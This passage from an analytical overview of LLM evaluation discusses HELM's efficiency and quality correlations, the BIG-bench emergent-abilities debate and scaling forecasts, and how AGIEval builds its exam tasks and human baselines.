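The low rates rise when the prompt is toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, a targeted test, YaLM produced toxic text 15.7% of the time after toxic prompts and 2.8% of the time after harmless ones.

### Efficiency

HELM measures how long a model takes to answer and, where the information exists, what it cost to train. The time for a request has two parts, because a model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its output token by token:

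Time = time to process the prompt + (time per output token × number of output tokens)

If a model takes 0.2 seconds to process the prompt and 0.03 seconds to generate each output token, a 50-token answer takes 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 seconds.

Raw timings would be misleading, since a slow reply may only mean that many customers were using the service at once. The team therefore calculated a "denoised" time, which removes such delays but still reflects the provider's own hardware and software. They also calculated an "idealised" time, which estimates how fast the model would run on standard chips and software. The denoised time is more useful to a customer, and the idealised time is better for comparing the models themselves. HELM could not provide the idealised time for every model, because calculating it requires knowing the model's architecture.

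The timings show that an accurate model can still be too slow for some uses. Text-davinci-002 ranked web passages well, but it needed 0.21 seconds for each one. A search engine would need more than six seconds to rank 30 passages this way, which is far too long, unless it processed them in parallel.

For training, HELM multiplies the number of chips by the power each one draws, the training time and an overhead of 1.1 for cooling and other losses. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on 128 chips for 35 days, with each chip drawing 0.283 kilowatts:

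128 × 0.283 × 35 × 24 × 1.1 ≈ 33,500 kilowatt-hours

Generating electricity at the data centre's location emitted about 0.41 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so training GPT-J released about 14 tonnes. For the largest GPT-3, HELM gives 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours and 552 tonnes. These are rough estimates. When a model's training location was unknown, HELM used the average emissions of American electricity. It gives no estimate for some models, such as AI21's, because too little information was available.

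### How the qualities relate

Liang and colleagues measured several qualities on the same tests, so they could check whether models that scored higher on one quality also tended to score higher on another. For each scenario, they calculated the correlation between every pair of qualities across all the models. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

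The strongest pattern was that accuracy, robustness and fairness rise together in every scenario. Liang and colleagues accept that this partly reflects how they measured robustness and fairness, but they still found the link between accuracy and fairness surprising. It is less surprising given that the robustness and fairness scores both use a model's worst result across several versions of each question. The original question is always one of those versions, so neither score can be higher than accuracy.

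To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that models' accuracies are spread evenly between 30% and 80%, and that each model then loses between 5 and 10 points at random. Although the loss is unrelated to accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and the reduced score is still about 0.995. Testing whether accurate models are more robust or fairer would require comparing the losses themselves.

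However, the definition does not guarantee a strong correlation. The correlation would have been much weaker if losses had varied between models as much as accuracy did. In the 2022 data, most losses were small and similar, with some large exceptions such as TNLG v2 on NarrativeQA. There were also smaller reversals, such as on HellaSwag, where Cohere's largest model was 1.2 points more accurate than TNLG v2 but about two points behind it on fairness.

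Accuracy and calibration had no consistent relationship, even across two multiple-choice tests of common sense, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85. A developer who wants trustworthy probabilities therefore has to check calibration for each use, and cannot infer it from accuracy or from another test.

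Models with higher fairness scores also tended to show more gender bias in their text, with an average correlation above 0.5. Liang and colleagues call this a clear and surprising trade-off. But HELM's fairness score largely measures accuracy, so the finding may mostly mean that accurate models write less balanced text. This may be because correct answers repeat imbalances in the source text. If most characters in a story are men, for example, a model that answers correctly will use more male words. HELM's measures can't distinguish this effect from the model's own bias.

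Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other qualities on average, because nearly all the toxicity rates were close to zero. More toxic models weren't necessarily more biased either. T0++ was the most toxic in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least gender-biased, while the largest GPT-3 was one of the four most biased and among the less toxic. There was also no strong overall trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Within one developer's family of models, the larger versions were more accurate and more expensive to run, but across families, slower models were not reliably more accurate.

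BBQ, a targeted test with multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, gave the clearest sign that a model can be both accurate and socially biased. Some of its questions are ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention an old and a young job applicant and then ask who had trouble with the computer. If the passage gives no more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and choosing the old applicant follows a stereotype.

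Text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of BBQ questions correctly, T0++ 48.4% and TNLG v2 44.9%. No other model exceeded 40%. On ambiguous questions, these three models' answers leaned towards common stereotypes, text-davinci-002's most of all, while the answers of all the other models leaned slightly against them.

This result is suggestive, but it rests on three models. BBQ offers three options per question, so guessing gets about 33% right, and most of the other models scored only a little higher. A model that barely understands a question has little chance to apply a stereotype to it, so the comparison may show that this kind of bias requires some understanding, not that bias grows as models improve. Text-davinci-002 also got only about one question in ten wrong. In ambiguous cases every stereotyped answer is wrong, so bias can have affected few of its answers. The pattern disappeared when the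 passage contained the answer. All the models then leaned against the stereotypes, and the three most accurate were in the middle of the group.

### The measures in later leaderboards

A more recent HELM leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), puts much less emphasis on the seven qualities. It compares models by their mean score across several benchmarks. The best model with public weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 0.786. Trustworthiness has a separate test, AraTrust, alongside tests of knowledge and language. Stanford CRFM reports that the overall leader, Arabic.AI's LLM-X, also came first on AraTrust. In 2022, Liang and colleagues had criticised this arrangement, in which most tests measure accuracy and other qualities get their own datasets. They wanted every quality measured on the same tasks so that trade-offs would be visible.

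The HELM software still includes measures of efficiency, bias and toxicity, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, so other researchers can apply them to new models. But under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM's volunteer maintainers will add no new evaluations, so the public leaderboards will not show whether the calibration errors and correlations above, which describe models from 2022, hold for the newest ones.

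## What BIG-bench tests and how its scores change with model size

The BIG-bench organisers invited other researchers to propose tasks through GitHub, a site for sharing software, whereas HELM's makers chose its tests themselves. The name BIG-bench stands for "Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark" and refers to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The organisers hoped to predict what larger models would be able to do, but researchers soon disagreed about whether such predictions are possible. Both sides drew much of their evidence from BIG-bench.

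### An open call for tasks

Reviewers judged each proposal on ten criteria. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists three: a task had to make sense to people, be too hard for current models, and require more than memorising the internet. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* adds that the tasks had to be new and cover many topics and languages. Because reviewers favoured tasks that models could not yet solve, a low average score in 2022 partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

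The 204 tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, physics, biology, child development, software and social bias, among other subjects. They include Sudoku, Swahili proverbs, the periodic table, and questions in Spanish about cryobiology, the study of life at low temperatures. The mix depends on which tasks people submitted, so an average over all tasks gives the most weight to the subjects that attracted the most contributors.

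Tasks come in two formats. The simpler one is a file of questions and their correct answers. Software sends each question to the model and compares its output with the correct answer. The other is a Python program that can send text to the model and read the reply, or look up the probability the model assigns to a particular continuation. The program can base each message on the previous reply, so it can run a conversation or a game such as twenty questions.

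The organisers ran the tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 and on several Google models, from about 2 million parameters to 540 billion for PaLM, the largest. BIG-G, a relative of Google's dialogue model LaMDA, came in a dense version, which uses all its weights for every token, and a sparse version, which uses only some of them. Two of the papers discussed below refer to BIG-G as LaMDA.

### Emoji films, chess and redefined symbols

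In one task, the model reads a row of emojis and has to name the film they represent. Given five solved examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 25% with 8 billion parameters, 55% with 62 billion, and 91% with 540 billion (Norelli, 2023, *Artificial Scientific Discovery*). The average human rater scored 92.6%.

In one chess task, the model is given a position as text and must find the one move that gives checkmate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the tasks on which no model did better than chance. Larger models did get steadily better at a related task, tracking the state of a chess game, so they had apparently learned something about chess.

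Norelli led the team that contributed the symbol interpretation task. The prompt first explains a set of emojis, for example that one is a red circle and another a blue square. It then shows two rows of six emojis, along with five sentences, and the model has to pick the sentence that fits both rows. For example, a sentence saying there are at most two yellow squares fits if neither row contains more than two. Other versions change the explanations. One spells the names backwards, and another gives each emoji a meaning that contradicts its appearance.

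All the models scored about 20% on this task, even in its plain version, which is what guessing among five options would produce. Norelli's statement that people fully solved the task is true only of the best raters. The average rater scored 36.8%.

### The human raters and BIG-bench Lite

The organisers also gave tasks to a team of human raters, who could search the internet while they worked. Results normally include both the average rater's score and the best rater's. The table shows some of the figures that Norelli reports, in per cent:

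| Task | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Average rater | Best rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films in emojis | 25.0 | 55.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| Describing a line of code | 15.0 | 26.7 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 100.0 |
| Hindu mythology | 34.9 | 77.7 | 95.4 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 33.3 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 100.0 |
| Symbol interpretation | 19.0 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Translating an invented language | 40.1 | 52.1 | 66.3 | 21.6 | 54.8 |
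| Persian reading comprehension | 27.6 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 1.5 | 30.0 |

The raters, whom Norelli describes as experts, cannot have been experts in every subject. They averaged 1.5% on Persian reading comprehension, probably because few of them could read Persian. Beating the average rater therefore means something different on each task. The best rater's score is the highest of several, so it probably includes some luck.

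All the tasks in the table belong to BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tasks that the organisers chose so that testing would take less computation. Synced describes Lite as representative of the whole. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) write in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that, as far as they know, the organisers never disclosed how they chose the tasks. Norelli writes that people attempted only these 24 tasks. This seems to be a mistake, because BIG-Bench Hard includes tasks from outside Lite, and its makers chose tasks by comparing models with the average human rater.

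### What the 2022 results showed

Average scores rose with model size, but slowly. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that BIG-G's accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, when given three solved examples, rose from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to about 42% with more than a hundred billion.

Synced and Norelli both report that models remained well below human performance overall. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* states that no model beat the best rater on any task, but in Norelli's figures the largest PaLM did so on four of the 24 Lite tasks, although one of those wins was 0.1% against 0%. It also beat the average rater on 17. The article gives the best model's score on Hindu mythology as about 76%, far below PaLM's 95.4%, so it probably uses results that did not include the largest PaLM with five examples.

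On BIG-bench, larger models were also better calibrated, whereas HELM found no consistent link between calibration and accuracy. Different types of model behaved similarly on BIG-bench, though sparse models had some advantage.

Social bias often grew with model size when the context was broad or ambiguous, and could shrink when it was narrow and clear. Synced adds that well-chosen prompts might steer the bias. Wei and colleagues list only five BIG-bench tasks on which scores got worse as models grew, and four of them concern social bias. One is a version of BBQ, the test of stereotypes that HELM also uses. On another BIG-bench version of BBQ, PaLM's score rose from 71.2% to 96.3% as the model grew. Most likely, the second version counts right answers and the first measures whether wrong answers follow stereotypes. A model can then get more answers right while its remaining mistakes follow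 stereotypes more closely, as with text-davinci-002 in HELM.

Larger models had so far done better on WinoGender, which tests for gender bias about jobs such as nurse and electrician, so bias did not grow with model size on every test.

### Steady improvement and sudden jumps

According to Norelli, scores on tasks that mainly require knowledge or memory improved gradually as models grew. Scores on tasks with several steps or strict metrics tended to improve little up to a certain size and then rise suddenly. Wei and colleagues call abilities that appear this way emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

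One BIG-bench task includes three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until the model reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Both then improved sharply. Scores followed a similar pattern on a task that involves unscrambling the letters of a word.

Wei and colleagues sorted all the tasks by how scores changed with size. They count 210 tasks, a few more than the usual 204, and their lists divide as follows:

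| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 | General knowledge, unit conversion, tracking a chess game |
| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Word unscrambling, Hindu mythology, logical deduction |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 | Films in emojis, English proverbs, logic grid puzzles |
| No model above chance | 45 | Checkmate in one move, Sudoku, symbol interpretation |
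| Other | 40 | Tasks with too few questions, or with scores unrelated to size |

About a third of the tasks, 67 of 210, showed a jump. Two of the researchers judged this together by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that "near-random" has no exact meaning. The evidence for some jumps also comes from very few models. PaLM came in only three sizes, with none between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether its score for describing code rose suddenly from 26.7% to 90.0%.

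Scores on the Hindu mythology task, which tests knowledge, jump as models get larger, so the lists don't fit neatly with the idea that knowledge grows smoothly and reasoning jumps. Wei and colleagues compared the keywords that contributors had given their tasks and found no clear trend in which kinds of task jumped. Relatively few tasks labelled as arithmetic or mathematics did, and tasks labelled as logical or causal reasoning did not jump especially often.

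The point at which scores jump also depends on more than model size. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both at least twice as big, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a better design, but testing every difference would have taken too much computing power.

A jump in scores can surprise researchers, as happened with Word in Context, a test outside BIG-bench in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suspected that this type of model was unsuited to the task. The largest PaLM model, of the same general type, later scored well above chance.

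### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose that a model gets steadily better at predicting each token as it grows, and that a test gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then:

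Chance of a fully correct answer = (chance of getting one token right)^(number of tokens)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy on each token | Expected wrong tokens | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

At a token accuracy of 0.60, a model averages four mistakes per ten-token answer and gets 0.6% of answers fully right. Raising accuracy to 0.80 removes two mistakes per answer and adds about 10 points to the exact-match score. Raising it again to 0.99 removes 1.9 mistakes but adds about 80 points. Exact-match scoring therefore makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

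Small tests exaggerate the effect. With a token accuracy of 0.50, a model gets about one answer in 1,000 fully right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens are not independent, but find that the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

They tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, which is the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right.

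A multiple-choice answer takes only one step, so mistakes cannot compound, but scores can still jump because accuracy has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.45 to 0.49 still gets no credit, and at 0.51 it gets a full point. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, and the jumps they examined disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so lower is better. In this example it falls from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24.

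They also counted how many jumps occurred under each metric. BIG-bench uses 39 main metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed occurred under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps than it appears, because most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, so jumps would be concentrated under them anyway. When Ye and colleagues kept only results scored by exact match, multiple-choice accuracy or one version of the summarization metric ROUGE, they retained 93% of the records they had at that stage.

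Schaeffer and colleagues gave a more convincing demonstration with image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. In one set of models, errors in reconstructing pictures fell steadily as model size increased. When the researchers counted only reconstructions whose error was below a cut-off, a sharp jump appeared. In another experiment, the ability to recognise handwritten characters seemed to emerge suddenly when a model earned a point only for getting several answers in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every jump in BIG-bench.

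Schaeffer and colleagues add that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. They put the total at about a million, although their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. The argument holds with the smaller number too. They also say that large models may still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applies to some of the published cases.

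### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation in 2022. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, using metrics that give partial credit, and all three still showed a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of these metrics, including BLEU and a version of ROUGE, are sharply non-linear, so a small drop in the error rate can raise the score a lot.

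For six tasks with jumps in score, Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed at chance, so those models were improving in a way the normal score did not measure. But on multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the wrong answers also rose, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at about the model size where accuracy improved. They attribute the shared rise to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, which improves the average for every option.

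The Brier score has a similar problem. Suppose a model guesses at random between two options and always gives its guess a probability of 1. It is right half the time, so its average Brier score is 0.5. A model that gives both options a probability of 0.5 gets a better score, 0.25, although it has no more information about the answer. Part of a smooth improvement in the Brier score could therefore come from models becoming less overconfident, without any progress towards the right answer.

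*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) instead compares models by their training loss, the error they make when predicting ordinary text. On two exam benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, performance started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This turning point appeared with accuracy and with two continuous metrics, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score. The study did not test this on BIG-bench, and researchers can locate the turning point only after some model has passed it.

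Other researchers think the argument depends partly on what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets Schaeffer and colleagues narrowly, as saying that if an ability is emergent because it is unpredictable, a metric that makes it predictable removes the emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one metric and rises smoothly on another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the call for continuous measures but still reports abrupt changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

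A jump in task success can matter even if a finer metric improves smoothly, because for many tasks an answer is useful only if all of it is right. In a personal note on the dispute, Niroula cites Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic. If a model answers 370 when asked to add 250 and 130, two of its three digits are correct, but the answer is wrong. Edit distance gives partial credit for such an answer, which helps researchers track progress but doesn't help someone who needs the sum.

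A smooth metric is most useful when it lets researchers predict the jump. This is easy in the ten-token example, where anyone who knows how token accuracy will rise can calculate when most answers will be fully correct. It is harder for real tasks, and Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict the size at which a task would start to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that this worries people who work on AI safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Smooth progress on a finer metric would provide a warning only if somebody had measured it beforehand and knew how it related to success.

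### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

Ye and colleagues tested how predictable BIG-bench scores are by training software on some results and using it to predict others. They collected 56,143 records, each with a model family, its number of parameters, a task, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score. The records cover 51 models from six families and 134 tasks, divided into 313 subtasks. They used only question files, and removed subtasks that had fewer than 100 questions or on which every model scored zero.

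They compared several methods. The simplest resemble film recommendation systems: they treat models as viewers and tasks as films, and fill in the missing ratings. Methods that also took account of model size, namely decision trees and a small neural network, did much better. The researchers measured success by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted score − actual score)² / Σ(average score − actual score)²

When Ye and colleagues hid a random tenth of the records, the neural network predicted the hidden scores with an R² above 0.95 and a typical error below five points on a scale of 100. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. The test is fairly easy, because if the remaining records include a model's scores on a task with one solved example and with three, the network can predict the score with two by choosing a number in between.

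A harder version hid all the results of certain model families on certain tasks. The software still had those families' results on other tasks, and other families' results on the hidden tasks. R² fell to 0.86. A developer would face a similar problem after testing a new family of models on part of BIG-bench and wanting to estimate its results on the rest.

In the random test, tasks with jumps were almost as predictable as other tasks, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. The arithmetic task was among the most predictable. Ye and colleagues think that the software predicted the jumps from similar records, such as those of another model family or the same model with a different number of examples. Such records are useful for filling gaps, but none exist when an ability first appears.

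Predicting a larger model from smaller ones was much harder. The researchers hid one model or setting completely and trained the software on the rest:

| What the software had to predict | R² | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with three solved examples, from zero to two | 0.93 | 6 |
| The largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 13 |
| The largest PaLM | 0.15 | 27 |

For the largest PaLM, the predictions were only slightly better than always guessing the average score. The software had data on only two smaller PaLMs and on no model as large as the one it had to predict. BIG-bench's organisers had hoped to forecast this kind of case. The high R² values in the easier tests show that BIG-bench results contain regular patterns, but they did not extend reliably to the next size up.

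Ye and colleagues used the same software to look for a smaller set of tasks that could stand in for the full suite. They chose a few subtasks, gave the software a new model family's scores on those alone, and measured how well it predicted the rest. They tried 5,000 random selections of each size and kept the best. They also grouped similar subtasks and took one from the middle of each group, which worked about as well as the best random selections or better. A good selection therefore needs variety, since similar subtasks provide much of the same information.

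Eight well-chosen subtasks, or 16 chosen at random, predicted the remaining results as well as the 24 in BIG-Bench Hard. BIG-bench Lite, which Ye and colleagues count as 42 subtasks, was also a poor choice for predicting them. In one case, estimates from BIG-Bench Hard ranked a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G above a version of GPT-3. On the full set, GPT-3 won 30.4% of comparisons and BIG-G won 14.3%, with the rest tied. Estimates from a better selection of 24 subtasks ranked the two models correctly.

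A selection like this saves money only if other models have already been run on the full suite, because the software needs their results to learn how tasks relate. The data cover six model families, so it is also uncertain whether the same subtasks would work for very different models. BIG-Bench Hard was created for a different purpose, so its poor result here does not mean it failed at that purpose.

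### Forecasting scores from computing power

Forecasting a larger model's performance means extending a curve beyond the data. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed that the curve that best fits past results may not best predict later ones. In one example, they fitted several curves to the error rates of an image recognition model as it saw more training pictures. The curves almost coincided on the available data but diverged beyond it. The closest fit had an exponent of −0.24, while −0.40 gave the best forecast. They therefore judge a curve by how well it predicts results held back from the fitting. Their own method, also tested on BIG-bench tasks, had to predict results for up to twice the amount of training covered by the fitted data. By comparison, the largest PaLM model has almost nine times as many parameters as the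 next largest.

More recent work asks a more practical question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate what score a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of computing power. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves, on six benchmarks that include BIG-Bench Hard. Models with the same amount of initial training can score very differently, because developers train them further in different ways. The researchers therefore looked for a boundary that 98% of models stay below, and described it with an S-shaped curve:

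Boundary score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

C is the number of calculations used in the initial training, y₀ is the curve's lower limit, and L is the distance between its lower and upper limits. The values a and b determine where the curve rises and how steeply. For 10²⁴ calculations, about three times the amount used for the largest GPT-3, the estimated boundary is 70% on BIG-Bench Hard and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

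To check whether such estimates last, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics test, too many newer models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. Developers had found ways to improve mathematics results with the same amount of initial training.

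The stable results are less impressive than they appear, because nearly all models should fall below the boundary and even a crude boundary can have close to 98% of models below it. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed its target by 2.2 points, while a flat line that didn't account for computing power missed by 3.6. The forecasts also covered short periods. The models came from mid-2022 to March 2025, and in the last two comparisons the researchers used one quarter's models to predict the next quarter's.

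Zhang and colleagues also tested the curve only on later developers' models whose computing power fell within the range that the earlier models had covered. Ye and colleagues tried a harder prediction with the largest PaLM, which was beyond the range of the data.

Further training also makes scores rise more steadily with computing power. Raw models with more initial training sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the boundary for models with further training rose much more consistently. Raw models were close to that boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. BIG-bench's 2022 curves came largely from raw models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so they may understate what those models could have done on some tasks after further training.

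## What AGIEval tests and how it compares models with people

Zhong and colleagues built AGIEval from university and professional entrance exams because many people sit them and institutions already rely on the results. Each year about 12 million students take the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and 1.7 million take the SAT, its American counterpart. Human results on these exams provide a reference point for a model's score, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks because AGIEval uses only part of each exam and takes its human figures from several kinds of source.

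### The exams

| Exam | Tasks | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | Nine: Chinese, English, history, geography, biology, chemistry, physics and two in mathematics | 2,080 | Published exam papers |
| SAT | Two: English and mathematics | 426 | Official practice tests |
| LSAT, for American law schools | Three: logical reasoning, reading comprehension and analytical reasoning | 1,000 | Earlier datasets of exams from 1991 to 2016 |
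| Chinese lawyer qualification exam | Two: legal knowledge and case analysis | 2,000 | JEC-QA |
| Chinese civil service exam | Two: the same logic questions in Chinese and in English | 1,302 | LogiQA |
| GRE and GMAT, for graduate and business schools | One: mathematics | 254 | AQuA-RAT |
| AMC and AIME, American school competitions | One: mathematics | 1,000 | MATH |

In one Gaokao biology question, the test-taker must pick the false statement from four about the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. An SAT question involves solving the equations 3x + 4y = −23 and 2y − x = −19, which gives x = 3 and y = −8. The LSAT's analytical reasoning questions are logic puzzles. In one, the test-taker must place eight books on three shelves, with at least two on each shelf and more on the bottom shelf than on the top, so the top shelf holds exactly two books and the bottom shelf at least three.

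AGIEval counts 4,731 of its 8,062 questions as Chinese and 3,331 as English. The Chinese total includes 306 questions from the Gaokao's English paper. The English total includes 651 civil service questions translated from Chinese, so the suite has 7,411 different questions.

### What AGIEval leaves out of the exams

Zhong and colleagues removed every question that needs a human marker, such as an essay, and kept only multiple-choice and fill-in questions. They wanted a score that any researcher could calculate automatically and that didn't depend on the marker. They also removed questions with pictures, because the models they could use in 2023 accepted only text.

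These decisions change some exams more than others. The Gaokao's Chinese paper loses its essay, so AGIEval measures how well a model reads Chinese but not how well it writes it. Geography loses the questions that depend on maps, and physics loses those that depend on diagrams. In mathematics, a model gets full credit for a lucky correct answer and none for a sound method that ends in a wrong number. AGIEval takes only mathematics from the GRE and GMAT, although the GMAT also tests writing and verbal reasoning.

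Human marking is possible but expensive. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), a later benchmark that also covers the Gaokao's subjective questions, employed more than 54 high school teachers to grade the answers.

### How official the questions are

Although Zhong and colleagues describe AGIEval as a collection of official exams, they collected only the Gaokao and SAT questions themselves. The other 5,556 questions, 69% of the total, come from datasets that other researchers had already built to test or train AI systems.

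The Gaokao and LSAT questions are the most clearly official. For the Gaokao, Zhong and colleagues cite a website of officially announced exam papers and answers in the 2024 version of their paper. The LSAT questions come from exams that candidates sat. The SAT questions are also official, but they come from practice tests published by the College Board, which runs the exam.

According to Zhong and colleagues, LogiQA draws on the civil service exam and JEC-QA on the judicial exam. LogiQA covers only the logic questions, although the real exam also tests general knowledge and language. No candidate took the English version of LogiQA. JEC-QA's makers had not released their test set, so Zhong and colleagues used questions from its training set.

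According to the AGIEval paper, the MATH questions come from the AMC and AIME, but a model faces a different test from the one competitors sit. The AMC is multiple choice, whereas AGIEval requires the model to produce the answer itself. AGIEval also mixes questions from contests of very different difficulty.

AQuA-RAT has the weakest support as a measure of exam performance. Ling and colleagues published it in 2017 for research on programs that solve algebraic word problems and explain their solutions. That research needs many worked examples, but not necessarily official ones. Zhong and colleagues present its 254 questions as GRE and GMAT mathematics without separating the two exams or giving dates. A score on this task measures how well a model solves algebraic word problems of that general type, but it is not good evidence of how the model would do on either exam.

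### Where the human scores come from

AGIEval gives two human scores for every task, one for average and one for top test-takers. Zhong and colleagues took the scores for MATH, LogiQA and JEC-QA from the papers that introduced those datasets. For the other exams, they estimated the two scores from those of the median test-taker and the top 1%, rescaled so that full marks equal 100.

A rescaled exam score is not the same as a percentage of correct answers, which is what the models get. SAT totals run from 400 to 1,600, so a student who gets everything wrong still receives 400. Dividing by 1,600 turns that into 25. AGIEval's average of 66 would correspond to a total of 1,056, which is only 55% of the way from the lowest possible total to the highest:

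(1,056 − 400) / (1,600 − 400) ≈ 0.55

The College Board converts the number of right answers to the SAT scale with a table that varies between tests, so even 55% is not the share of questions the student got right.

AGIEval cannot have converted every exam score by simply dividing it by the maximum. LSAT scores run from 120 to 180, so dividing by 180 would always give at least 67, yet AGIEval's average for the LSAT is 56. Zhong and colleagues may have subtracted the 120 first, in which case 56 corresponds to a score of about 154, or they may have started from the number of right answers. Their one-sentence description of the method doesn't make clear which they did. Simple division would be most misleading for the GRE's mathematics scale, which runs from 130 to 170, because the lowest possible score would become 76. AGIEval gives an average of 85 for the combined GRE and GMAT task but doesn't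 explain how it combined the two exams into one figure.

The human scores also cover different questions from the models' scores. A Gaokao student's mark includes partial credit and the essays and long answers that AGIEval removed. AGIEval applies the same human average to several tasks, using 56 for all three LSAT sections and 66 for both SAT sections. The two Gaokao mathematics tasks share an average of 73, although only one is multiple choice.

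MATH's average of 40 is weak for a different reason. It comes from the dataset's own paper, and it cannot be competitors' average score because no competition uses that mixture of questions. Small gaps between models and people on AGIEval therefore mean very little, though large ones can still be informative.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The scores below come from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model saw no solved examples and wrote out its reasoning before it answered. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others, as the next section explains. All figures are percentages, apart from the rescaled human scores:

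| Task | Average human | Top human | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 66 | 94 | 70.9 | 95.0 |
| SAT English | 66 | 94 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 56 | 91 | 62.1 | 85.1 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 52.6 | 80.6 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 56 | 91 | 22.6 | 34.4 |
| GRE and GMAT mathematics | 85 | 100 | 55.9 | 73.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 40 | 90 | 31.9 | 47.7 |
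| Civil service logic, English | 86 | 95 | 39.9 | 57.8 |
| Civil service logic, Chinese | 88 | 96 | 38.9 | 57.5 |
| Lawyer exam, knowledge | 71 | 78 | 21.2 | 31.9 |
| Lawyer exam, cases | 58 | 85 | 19.6 | 29.8 |
| Gaokao English | 69 | 91 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Gaokao history | 64 | 85 | 50.2 | 76.5 |
| Gaokao geography | 65 | 85 | 55.8 | 72.4 |
| Gaokao biology | 68 | 89 | 42.4 | 71.9 |
| Gaokao chemistry | 66 | 86 | 33.8 | 52.2 |
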